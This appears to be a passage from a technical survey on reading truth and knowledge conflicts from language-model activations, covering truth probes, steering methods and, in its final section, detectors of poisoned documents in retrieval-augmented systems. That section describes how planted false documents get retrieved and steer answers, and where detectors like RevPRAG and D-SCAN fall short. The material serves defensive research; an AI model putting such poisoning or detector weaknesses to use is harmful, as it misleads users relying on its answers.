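A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss does not single out truth. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal. The probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. This gives zero loss because the two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. The result proves only that such a probe can exist, and whether training finds it depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

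Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS was supposed to detect whether a review was positive, but its accuracy fell to 50%, and many runs perfectly separated the prompts by their final word instead. Two other unsupervised methods did the same. The result was similar when the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice. In a subtler version, which Varma explained in a talk of the same title, Alice was an anti-capitalist who never answered correctly about companies but was right about everything else. About half of the CCS probes learned her answers. This case is close to what a lie detector has to handle, because the detector must find the model's own belief rather than that of a character in the prompt.

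This problem remains unsolved. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods and found none reliable. On comments from a political fact-checking site, most methods picked up a comment's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the comment was correct. Training a probe on easy labelled examples, in this case comparisons of numbers, didn't fix this. Methods also performed worse when nearly all the training examples were of one kind. Sets of unlabelled real documents will probably have this imbalance, since most of the documents will be harmless.

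### Negation and the polarity direction

Training on labels doesn't prevent a similar mistake with the word "not". By 2023 researchers had noticed that probes trained on affirmative statements often failed on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggested that such a probe may partly track how closely two things are associated. Lima and Peru are closely associated in both "Lima is in Peru", which is true, and "Lima is not in Peru", which is false. In the invented example below, the first number tracks truth and the second tracks association.

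| Statement | True? | Activation | Affirmative direction (2, 4) | General direction (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima is in Peru | Yes | (1, 2) | 10 | 4 |
| Lima is in Chad | No | (−1, −2) | −10 | −4 |
| Lima is not in Chad | Yes | (1, −2) | −6 | 4 |
| Lima is not in Peru | No | (−1, 2) | 6 | −4 |

The difference of means for the two affirmative statements is (2, 4). It separates them well and gets both negated statements backwards.

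Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The other separates them too, but the sign flips when the statement is negated, hence the name polarity direction. Both can be calculated from the truth direction $\mathbf{t}_A$ of the affirmative statements and the truth direction $\mathbf{t}_N$ of the negated ones:

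$$\mathbf{t}_G \propto \mathbf{t}_A + \mathbf{t}_N, \qquad \mathbf{t}_P \propto \mathbf{t}_A - \mathbf{t}_N$$

In the example, $\mathbf{t}_A$ = (2, 4) and $\mathbf{t}_N$ = (2, −4). Adding them cancels the association and leaves (4, 0), the general direction $\mathbf{t}_G$, which classifies all four statements correctly. Subtracting them gives (0, 8), the polarity direction $\mathbf{t}_P$. Modeling $\mathbf{t}_G$ and $\mathbf{t}_P$ separately lets a classifier separate truth from association. Bürger and colleagues reported 94% accuracy for their classifier, both on factual statements and on lies that models told in more realistic scenarios.

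*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports an equally stark effect in a real model, the small, open Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, meaning it almost always scored false negated statements above true ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated statements. Vicidomini also took pairs of one true and one false statement, some affirmative and some negated, and found the most prominent direction among their differences without using labels. It was almost exactly the polarity direction (cosine similarity 0.959, where 1 means the same direction) and had little to do with general truth (0.157). Farquhar and colleagues' objection therefore applies to this model even without inserted distractor words.

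### The direction depends on layer, task and instructions

Most of the early studies fitted a direction at one layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. But between layers 4 and 10, they almost always scored false negated statements as truer than true ones. The probes worked on both kinds of statement only in the middle layers.

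The two directions that Bürger and colleagues identified help explain this. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction accounted for more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how models represent truth. A builder who tests only affirmative statements could therefore pick layer 5 and not notice a problem.

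Truth directions were also much weaker when the model had to work something out. Statements with one arithmetic operation ("37 + 15 = 52") separated well, but only in later layers, and statements with two or three operations separated poorly. Counting statements about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", caused no difficulty, probably because the model only has to check that both cities are in France. Performance dropped with three cities. With five, a probe trained on that task had an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on the two-city version had an AUROC of 0.57. Longer tasks also have longer sentences, which may explain part of the drop. Either way, a truth probe may well miss a wrong total in a planted document, even when the model could do the sum in writing.

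Adding an instruction also changed the direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the ones fitted on bare statements. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions, and an irrelevant sentence of the same length changed the direction less. In the Llama models, the instruction also helped some probes transfer between tasks. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic did poorly on simple facts without the instruction but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. In the Gemma models, transfer improved between other pairs of tasks, so these results don't provide a general rule for choosing an instruction.

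Training a model to be an assistant can move its truth directions as well. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that this training moved sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) further from other kinds of untruth in activation space. Probes trained on factual truth then failed to detect sycophancy, and vice versa. There was still a direction that worked across all the domains, but finding it required training data from all of them.

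### How context rotates the truth vector

A detector of poisoned documents has to work on prompts that contain documents, and those also change the geometry. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, told four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute a statement, with and without a passage of relevant text. For each statement they subtracted the activation before the false completion from the activation before the true one. This gave a truth vector without context, $\mathbf{v}_{nc}$, and another with context, $\mathbf{v}_{c}$. They then measured the angle between the two and their relative size:

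$$\theta = \arccos\frac{\mathbf{v}_{c}\cdot\mathbf{v}_{nc}}{\|\mathbf{v}_{c}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}_{nc}\|}, \qquad \text{relative magnitude} = \frac{\|\mathbf{v}_{c}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{v}_{nc}\|^2}$$

(This $\theta$ is an angle, unlike the direction $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ above.) If the vector is (2, 0) without context and (2, 2) with it, the angle is 45° and the relative magnitude is 8/4 = 2. A probe that uses only the first coordinate would find the same separation with and without context, but it would find none if context had turned the vector by 90°.

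The two vectors were close to perpendicular in the early layers. The angle between them then fell sharply, reaching its minimum near layer 15 in the two larger models and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller ones, before levelling off or rising again. It never reached zero. Context usually made the vector longer, especially in the middle layers. Passages that contradicted the model's stored knowledge turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it, and in three of the four models the angle for contradictory passages grew again in the later layers.

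The extra rotation may therefore be a signal of belief conflict in its own right, but it's less clear that the rotating vectors represent truth. Each statement's vector is the difference between supporting the statement and refuting it, and whether the statement is true determines only the vector's sign. Swapping all the labels would reverse both vectors without changing the angle between them or their relative magnitude. The measurements would thus look the same if the vectors represented agreement with a statement rather than truth.

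### Readable or used

A successful probe shows that truth can be read from a model's activations, but the model might not use that information when it answers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) lists use as one of four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like. The representation should track the truth (accuracy), treat logically related statements consistently (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity) and affect what the model does (use).

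Researchers test use by steering, which means changing the activations along the direction while the model runs and watching the output. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama models a prompt with two translation statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for the model to label. When the third was false, they added the truth direction to its activations, scaled so that the probe would score the average false statement like the average true one. They measured the effect as

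$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

where $D$ is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. If $D$ is normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and steering raises it to 0.48 for the false ones, the effect is 1.28/1.6 = 0.8. An effect of 1 means that the model labels steered false statements TRUE as confidently as real true ones. The results for the 13-billion-parameter model were:

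| Training statements | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Likely and unlikely text, not factual | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The two methods classified the translations about equally well, so classification accuracy did not reveal this difference. The four-point example shows how it can arise. Adding (4, 0) moves the average false statement from (−2, 0) to (2, 0), the average true statement's position. Moving it along the logistic regression direction far enough to produce the same change in score takes it to about (0.8, −1.8) instead. The difference between the methods was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model.

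Steering shows that a direction affects the output, but it doesn't show that the direction represents truth. The probes in the last row of the table learned to distinguish probable from improbable text and were unreliable at classifying true and false statements, yet their difference of means flipped the labels almost as well as the one from cities. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true translations also tend to be probable text.

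Models may learn to use such a direction because it helps them predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel and colleagues (2025) found that a toy network first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false along a line, which improved its predictions. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. They probed both the residual stream and single attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside an attention block. Large models did well on accuracy, steering reliably changed their behaviour, and training on varied data gave directions that held across domains. Coherence was only moderate, which is the main concern for a detector because a probe might score both a claim and its negation as true. The results were particularly encouraging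 for single heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard argue that models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts of belief.

### Choosing the layer, token, statements and method

The sensible way to choose a layer is to train a probe at each one and compare the probes on held-out statements that include negations. However, picking the best of many layers inflates the result. Vicidomini measured this inflation by randomly swapping which statement in each of 45 pairs counted as true and repeating the whole search 200 times. With these random labels, the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 in 5% of the searches, compared with 0.938 for the real labels. On a small dataset, a best-layer AUROC of 0.65 may therefore be due to chance.

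Probes are usually trained on activations at the full stop that ends the statement. Marks and Tegmark copied activations from a prompt with a true statement into one with a false statement, one position at a time, and found that those at the end of the statement, including its punctuation, strongly influenced whether the model answered TRUE or FALSE. The full stop is also the same token in every statement. When Vicidomini left it out, probes had an average AUROC of 0.534 before the first layer, so they were picking up the last word. The choice of token is harder in a conversation. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie came earlier.

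The statements used to fit the direction should cover facts the model has learned. Vicidomini's direction reached 0.938 on common facts but 0.792 on more obscure ones, and the model could complete only about a third of the obscure statements. The statements should also resemble the text the detector will be used on, with the same kinds of instruction and context, and their wording should vary because truth probes perform worse on unusual phrasing. These choices don't establish whether a probe measures truth or just the answer a reader would expect.

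When labels are available and the statements cover a narrow range, the difference of means is the easiest method to fit and the best one for steering. Logistic regression may be the better classifier when the statements are more mixed. On a blend of two datasets, Vicidomini's single direction, fitted to the differences between true and false statements, fell to 0.638, while a logistic probe on the same activations reached 0.841. CCS makes sense only when nobody can supply labels. In that case, it's worth checking whether the probe responds to a distracting word or opinion added to the prompts, as Farquhar and colleagues did.

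## Detecting a conflict between the prompt and stored knowledge

A truth direction scores statements one at a time, and it shifts when the prompt contains a document. To find documents that contradict a model's stored knowledge, researchers can instead train a probe to distinguish passages that agree with that knowledge from passages that don't. Zhao and colleagues ran the first such experiment, mainly on the 32-layer Llama 3 8B.

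### Building the probe

They asked the model each question without any passage and recorded its most likely answer as its stored answer. They then paired the question with two passages, one supporting the stored answer and one giving a different answer. In NQ-Swap, their main dataset, the contradicting passage is a copy of the original in which another name of the same type replaces the answer. For example, "Malabo, on the island of Bioko, is the capital" might become "Bata, on the island of Bioko, is the capital".

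The probe's input is the activations at the last token of the prompt. Both versions end with the same token, so these activations can differ only because attention has brought in information from the passage. Zhao and colleagues fitted a logistic probe at each layer and added the penalty $0.0003\sum_j |w_j|$ to the usual loss. The penalty pushes weights that contribute little towards zero, which limits overfitting when each activation has 4,096 numbers. They trained every probe 20 times with different random seeds.

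They also kept the training and test questions separate, which can change a probe's measured accuracy. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained the same kind of probe on Qwen2.5-7B and compared two ways of splitting NQ-Swap. A random split often puts one version of a passage in the training set and its near-copy, with the opposite label, in the test set. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24% with the random split, far below guessing, and 56% when both versions were kept in the same set.

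In Llama 3 8B, the probe performed at chance in the early layers. Its accuracy began to rise around layer 8, peaked at about 90% near layer 14, then declined slightly. After the peak, probes on the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks did clearly worse than probes on the residual stream. The residual stream therefore seems to carry forward information about the conflict from earlier layers, with later blocks adding little. Llama 2 7B showed a similar pattern on NQ-Swap and two other datasets. Yen's probe reached about 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, but at a later layer (20 of 28).

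A single reading at the end of the prompt may miss a conflict that arises while the model is reasoning. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) therefore trains a probe that scores every token as the model generates it. Tokens with a conflict are rare in long reasoning, so the training procedure gives them extra weight because the probe could otherwise do well in training by never reporting a conflict.

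### Predicting which source wins

Detecting a contradiction isn't enough to predict whether the model will answer from the passage or from its stored knowledge. To study this, Zhao and colleagues took only the contradicting passages and sorted them by whether the model's answer matched the passage or the stored fact. They trained a second probe to predict the answer's source before the model produced it, and the probe did better at later layers, up to about layer 16.

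The conflict signal peaks a couple of layers earlier, so they suggest that the model first detects the conflict and then selects which source to use. Fouilhé and colleagues' results are compatible with this. They converted the residual stream at every layer directly into next-word probabilities, and the stored answer and the prompt's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the network. But the model may not use the information at the layer where a probe reads it best, and a two-layer gap between probes trained on different data is weak evidence for a two-step process.

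Zhao and colleagues also noticed that the residual stream has a different shape when the model follows the passage. From about layer 20 to layer 30, a few large values dominate the vector more than they do when the model uses its stored answer. They call this skewness, and one of their measures of it is kurtosis:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})^4}{\left[\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\bar{x})^2\right]^2}$$

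Here $d$ is the number of values in the vector and $\bar{x}$ is their average. The vectors (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) have about the same length, but the first has a kurtosis of 1 and the second has a kurtosis of 2, because two entries account for all of its length. In the experiment, the length of the vectors also barely differed between the two groups. Nobody has explained the pattern, and it appears too late in the network to have caused a decision that was already readable at layer 16.

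Predicting whether an answer follows the prompt or stored knowledge is also harder outside the training domain. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, trained a probe on questions about capitals and Olympic winners, then applied it to programming tasks where the prompt declares a function obsolete. The probe worked well on the kind of question it was trained on, but its accuracy on code stayed near 50% at most layers and peaked at 80.65%, in the largest of three Llama models. Every test prompt contained a conflict, and the labels marked only which source the answer followed. The 80.65% therefore doesn't measure how well the probe can separate contradicting documents from harmless ones, although Bae and colleagues describe the task as detecting knowledge conflicts.

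### Changing the outcome with SpARE

If the activations that predict an answer's source also help determine that source, editing them should change the answer. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a method called SpARE, which uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. For Llama 3 8B, the dictionary has 131,072 vectors, or features, and ideally each one represents a single concept. Editing features should therefore be more precise than editing the raw activation, where every number is involved in many concepts.

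To find the relevant features, they ran the model on contradicting passages and again grouped the prompts by which source the answer followed. They measured the mutual information between each feature's value and the answer's source, and kept the most informative features. Each of these favours the passage if its average value is higher when the answer follows the passage, and otherwise favours memory.

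To push the model towards memory, SpARE removes features that favour the passage and adds features that favour memory. Let $z_i$ be the current value of feature $i$, and let $c_i$ and $m_i$ be its typical values in the passage group and the memory group. SpARE sets $c_i$ to zero unless the feature favours the passage, and $m_i$ to zero unless it favours memory. The edit is then

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \sum_i \big[\max(m_i - z_i,\, 0) - \min(z_i,\, c_i)\big]\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

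where $\mathbf{f}_i$ is the feature's vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$, a passage feature with a current value of 2 and a typical value of 3 loses 2, since there is no more to remove. A memory feature at 1 with a typical value of 4 gains 3. Pushing the model towards the passage reverses the roles.

The results for Llama 3 8B, with edits at layers 13 to 16 on the last token only, were:

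| Dataset | Pushed towards | Desired answer before | Desired answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | Memory | 26.6% | 47.5% |
| NQ-Swap | The passage | 42.7% | 77.7% |
| Macnoise | Memory | 19.0% | 30.7% |
| Macnoise | The passage | 69.4% | 92.2% |

The features therefore affect the answer, although the model gave its stored answer less than half the time even after steering. The edit has to both remove and add features. When Zhao and colleagues only removed features, the model gave neither answer, and when they only added features, it did worse than with no edit. Edits worked best in the middle layers, where the conflict is also easiest to detect.

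However, SpARE selects features by whether the model followed the passage or its memory, and all the prompts it uses for this contain a conflict. It therefore shows that these features matter, but not whether the model uses the conflict signal itself. The two are connected, since pushing the model towards memory at layer 15 immediately made the conflict harder for the first probe to detect, and pushing the model towards the passage made the conflict easier to detect. If the same happens without steering, a conflict probe at a later layer partly measures whether the model is about to follow the passage. Its score would then be lower for a false document that the model is about to ignore.

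### Attention heads that change roles

Earlier work divided attention heads into "memory heads", which promote the stored answer, and "context heads", which promote the prompt's answer. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that these roles depend on how the prompt presents the false claim, which makes the heads a less convenient place to put a detector. Their dataset, ParaConflict, contradicts each fact either in one sentence or in a coherent paragraph with invented supporting evidence.

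Researchers switched off attention heads in a small Gemma model and measured how its answer changed. They first tested prompts that contradicted the model's stored knowledge in one sentence, and picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer. When the contradiction was a coherent paragraph, removing two of those four heads lowered that probability. Removing one of these two raised it by 13 percentage points with one-sentence contradictions and lowered it by 17 with paragraphs.

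Helpful edits also interfered with each other. With coherent paragraphs, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the best head raised it to 0.12, and switching off the best three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it to only 0.14. A head's behaviour depends on what it receives from earlier layers, so an edit in one layer can change what a later head does.

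Li and colleagues avoid this problem by running the model twice. The first run records the outputs of a few heads that had a consistent effect across all types of conflict, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs at the same places. With coherent paragraphs, this raised the share of correct stored answers from 0.2% to 73.4% on average. Making the edits in a single run raised it to 52.7%.

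They also give a mathematical reason why one head might serve both sources. They analyse a two-layer network trained on two tasks, recalling a fact about a subject and copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. The same head in the second layer can learn both. When a prompt triggers both tasks, the network gives the stored fact if

$$e^{C_2}C_4 > e^{C_1}C_3$$

and copies from the prompt if the inequality is reversed. $C_1$ and $C_2$ measure how strongly the head attends to the copied word and to the subject, and $C_3$ and $C_4$ how strongly it then promotes the corresponding answer. In this toy network, nothing represents the disagreement. The two answers simply compete, and the stronger one wins.

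### Model, wording and task

Whether a model answers from the passage or from memory also depends on factors largely unrelated to how believable the passage is. Across the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, model size had a correlation of 0.53 with the share of stored answers. Models also tended to give the stored answer more often for countries that people write about often, although this effect disappeared in two of the larger Qwen models. Training after the initial stage had no consistent effect. Instruction training made the Ministral models give the stored capital 41 percentage points more often, while post-training made the Qwen models do so 10 points less often.

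Irrelevant text can change whether a model follows the prompt or its stored knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells between a false statement about a capital city and the question. The share of answers following the false statement rose from 29% to 93% in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, but fell by up to 39 percentage points in some Ministral models. A coherent passage supporting the false statement made every model follow the prompt more often.

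The effect of a contradiction also depends on the task. Sun and colleagues gave models the same contradictions in tasks that need different kinds of knowledge. In one example, the model believes that boulders thrown up by an asteroid made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. In the plausible contradiction, Mars's gravity made them, and in the implausible one, a witch's dance party did. Contradictions made little difference when the model only had to copy the sentence containing the answer. When it had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with passages that matched its beliefs, 71.8% with implausible contradictions and 33.7% with plausible ones.

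These studies measured answers, so they don't show whether the conflict signal varies as much as the behaviour. It might, because a model that only has to copy a sentence about the capital may never retrieve "Malabo", which would leave little for the sentence to conflict with. A probe trained on question answering therefore needs separate tests on summarising, extraction and any other task the system will do with its documents.

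### Does the probe detect disagreement?

Zhao and colleagues conclude from their 90% accuracy that models register knowledge conflicts internally. But the two sets of passages their probe separates may differ in more than whether they contradict the model's stored knowledge. For instance, a passage that puts Bata on Bioko reads oddly because the rest of the sentence still describes Malabo. The original passages in NQ-Swap also come from Wikipedia, which models are trained on, so a probe could be distinguishing familiar text from altered text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) notes that crude swaps make a passage seem implausible, whereas models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time in an earlier study.

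Results on ConflictQA provide some evidence against the simplest version of this objection. The conflict signal followed the same pattern across layers there, although the contradicting passages are fluent text rather than edited copies. But these passages argue for something false, and they may differ from the supporting ones in tone or detail. The probe's failure in the early layers doesn't answer the objection either, because any property of the passage, including oddness, takes several layers to reach the last token.

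A control using facts the model does not know would separate these explanations. A researcher would collect questions the model can't answer without a passage, make the same kind of swaps, and apply the finished probe without retraining it.

| | Original passage | Passage with a swapped name |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the fact | Agrees with the model | Odd, and contradicts the model |
| The model doesn't know the fact | Nothing to agree with | Odd, but contradicts nothing stored about the answer |

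Suppose the probe separates original from swapped passages with an AUROC of 0.95 when the model knows the fact. If the AUROC drops to 0.55 for unknown facts, most of the signal depends on stored knowledge. If it is still 0.90, the probe mainly detects swaps and might miss a well-written false document.

None of the studies described here ran this control on a conflict probe. Zhao and colleagues compared only supporting and contradicting passages. Other studies remove unknown facts first. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), which studies conflicts involving images, drops every fact that the model fails to recall. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), which examines whether models openly mention a conflict in their answers or reasoning, uses only questions that all its models repeatedly answer correctly. This filtering makes sense for studying conflict, but it removes the unknown facts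 that would serve as the control group.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closest to the missing control in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* They compared a model's average activations with and without a passage before the question, and built a separate steering direction from the difference for passages that contradicted the stored answer, agreed with it or were irrelevant. They then used each direction to push Llama 3.1 8B towards its stored answers on prompts that contradicted them.

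| Passages used to build the direction | Stored answers, ParaConflict | Stored answers, Macnoise |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 15.9% | 46.2% |
| Contradicting | 86.5% | 73.5% |
| Agreeing | 72.6% | 67.1% |
| Irrelevant | 74.0% | 62.1% |

Most of what Lou and colleagues' method finds seems to be the effect of having any passage in the prompt. On ParaConflict, irrelevant passages produced 58 of the 71 points of improvement, and the three directions were very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90. Contradicting passages had the strongest effect, so the direction does capture more than a general sensitivity to context, as Lou and colleagues point out. Zhao and colleagues' probe avoids this particular problem because both of its groups contain a relevant passage, but Lou and colleagues used only facts the model knew, so their comparison doesn't address swapped names.

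Yen tested the inference differently, by applying the NQ-Swap probe to a new task. Yen changed a year in each of a set of biographies, then had Qwen2.5-7B split them into separate claims and correct any errors. Sometimes the model restored the original year and sometimes it copied the altered one. The probe separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.98 at the last layer, but random directions at that layer scored anywhere from 0.09 to 0.91, so the high score is weaker evidence of a general conflict signal than it appears. After correcting for the number of layers tried, Yen found that only the last layer beat random directions, and only under two of three ways of drawing them. The probe did much worse, at 0.70 or below, on claims that involved copying or recall but no conflict, so it probably wasn't detecting only the difference between copying and recall. This test also had no group of unknown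 facts.

Facts a model doesn't know tend to involve obscure people and places, so with the unknown-fact control, the two rows of the first table above would also differ in how familiar the names are. *MemoReason* (2026) uses paired templates to vary familiarity and conflict separately, but it measures only answers. A cleaner design would keep the passages fixed and vary the model. One copy of a model could be trained on biographies of invented people, as Pham and colleagues did for a different purpose, and another left untouched. A passage with a swapped university would then contradict only the trained copy, and since both copies read the same text, its oddness couldn't explain a difference between them. Each copy would need its own probe, because a probe fitted to one may not work on the other. The unknown-fact control is simpler and needs no new training, because the dataset already includes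 the questions a model gets wrong without a passage.

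## Flagging poisoned documents

Many AI systems look things up before they answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program called a retriever turns the user's question and every document in a collection into vectors. It picks the few documents whose vectors are most similar to the question's and puts them in the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. RAG gives a model access to facts too new or specialised for its training data, but it also lets anyone who can get a page into the collection influence the answers.

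A poisoned document works if the retriever selects it for the attacker's chosen question and the model then gives the attacker's chosen answer, such as that Fuji is the highest mountain in the world. Some attackers plant commands instead of false claims, which is a different detection problem. An obvious defence is to run a conflict probe on the retrieved documents. The best-developed detectors that look inside the model work differently, and it isn't clear that they respond at all to disagreement between a document and the model's stored knowledge.

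### RevPRAG

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) presented an early detector in *RevPRAG*. It reads the activations of the prompt's last token, as Zhao and colleagues' conflict probe does, but from all layers at once. The researchers took 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. For half the questions, the model read accurate text and answered correctly, and for the other half it read poisoned text and gave the attacker's answer.

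They then trained a neural network to turn each set of activations into a new vector, so that cases of the same kind end up close together. Training uses three cases at a time: an anchor $a$, a case $p$ of the same kind and a case $n$ of the other kind. The loss is

$$L = \max\big(D(a,p) - D(a,n) + m,\; 0\big)$$

where $D$ is the distance between two of the new vectors and $m$ is a fixed margin. With a margin of 1, an anchor that is 2 away from $p$ and 2.5 away from $n$ gives a loss of 0.5, and the loss reaches zero once $n$ is at least 3 away. To judge a new answer, RevPRAG finds the closest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

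The table gives the range over five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Poisoned answers caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 98.2–99.4% | 0.6–1.9% |
| HotpotQA | 97.0–98.5% | 1.6–7.0% |
| MS-MARCO | 97.8–99.9% | 0.1–2.5% |

Detection stayed above 96% with other retrievers, with two other ways of generating the poison, and with one to five poisoned texts per question. Tan and colleagues suggest handling new kinds of attack by collecting new examples and retraining.

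These results are impressive, but they don't show what signal the detector uses. The poisoned and clean examples differ in who wrote the text and whether the answer is right, as well as in any conflict with stored knowledge, and the labels don't depend on whether the model already knew the answer. One of the five models, GPT2-XL, dates from 2019 and probably has no stored answer to many of the questions. A detector that relied on disagreement with stored knowledge should do poorly on such a model, yet RevPRAG did about as well on it as on Llama 2 13B. More likely, it relies mostly on something else, such as the style of machine-written poisoned text.

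A comparison with a text classifier supports the same conclusion. On HotpotQA with Llama 3 8B, a classifier that read only the retrieved text caught 95.6% of the poisoned cases and flagged 1.8% of the clean ones, while RevPRAG caught 97.3% and flagged 1.7%. RevPRAG's advantage was larger on the other two datasets, where the text classifier flagged 6–7% of clean cases and RevPRAG flagged about 1%.

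### Attention that concentrates on the poison

D-SCAN, a detector from Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, looks for a different trace. When an attention block moves information to a new token, it gives each earlier token a weight. D-SCAN adds up the weights that the words of the answer give to each retrieved document, divides by the document's length, and measures how evenly the result is spread:

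$$d_k = \frac{1}{L_k}\sum_{t}\sum_{j \in D_k}\alpha_{t,j}, \qquad w_k = \frac{d_k}{\sum_i d_i}, \qquad H = -\sum_k w_k \ln w_k$$

Here $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the attention weight from answer token $t$ to token $j$ of document $D_k$, and $L_k$ is the document's length. $H$ is the entropy, which is high when attention is spread evenly across the documents. With five documents, $H$ is 1.61 when each has a share of 0.2, and falls to 1.27 when two poisoned documents have 0.4 each and the other three split the rest equally. D-SCAN feeds $H$ and several similar measurements into a linear classifier.

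Ren, Luo and colleagues also found that poisoned answers were more confident than clean ones, which they call blind confidence. The model assigned a higher average probability to the words it generated, and ten answers to the same question were more alike. This makes poisoned answers harder to catch with detectors that look for hesitation, and it suggests that a model often shows no outward sign of conflict between two answers after reading a poisoned document.

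The main test used three datasets whose questions require facts from several documents. Each clean case had five Wikipedia documents, and in each poisoned case two of the five were replaced. The table shows AUROC. The Qwen models read the text without training for the task.

| Detector | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten answers per question | 0.934 | 0.833 | 0.906 |
| D-SCAN, one answer per question | 0.874 | 0.801 | 0.881 |
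| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.854 | 0.788 | 0.850 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.570 | 0.535 | 0.555 |
| RevPRAG | 0.753 | 0.713 | 0.741 |

D-SCAN scored highest, but when it was given only one answer per question, it beat Qwen2.5-7B by only 0.01 to 0.03. The other text-only detectors did worse than Qwen2.5-7B, including larger ones, so the choice of text-only detector matters a lot. All the text-only detectors date from 2024 or 2025.

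RevPRAG's scores are surprisingly low in Ren, Luo and colleagues' tests. Its AUROC was 0.71, but its earlier results on the same dataset with a similar model imply an AUROC of at least 0.95, since it caught 97.3% of positive cases and flagged only 1.7% of harmless ones. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of a positive case. Ren, Luo and colleagues count every prompt containing poisoned text, even when the model still answered correctly, whereas RevPRAG was trained to detect answers the attacker wanted.

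D-SCAN flags failed attacks too, although it works better on successful ones. Flagging failed attacks is useful because an operator can remove the poisoned document before it succeeds against a different question or model. D-SCAN measures how strongly a document influences the answer, so it doesn't need the model to have a belief about the subject. It could in principle catch a falsehood about something the model has never heard of, but it could also flag an honest document that is the only one with the answer.

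However, *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026), an audit of 21 published evaluations of poisoning defences, found that the poisoned documents in D-SCAN's test data were 119 to 162 words long, while the clean ones had exactly 100. Word count alone separates them with an AUROC of 0.999, higher than D-SCAN's own. D-SCAN can't simply be counting words, or it would have scored higher, but length enters its formula directly, and this dataset can't show how much of the score depends on it.

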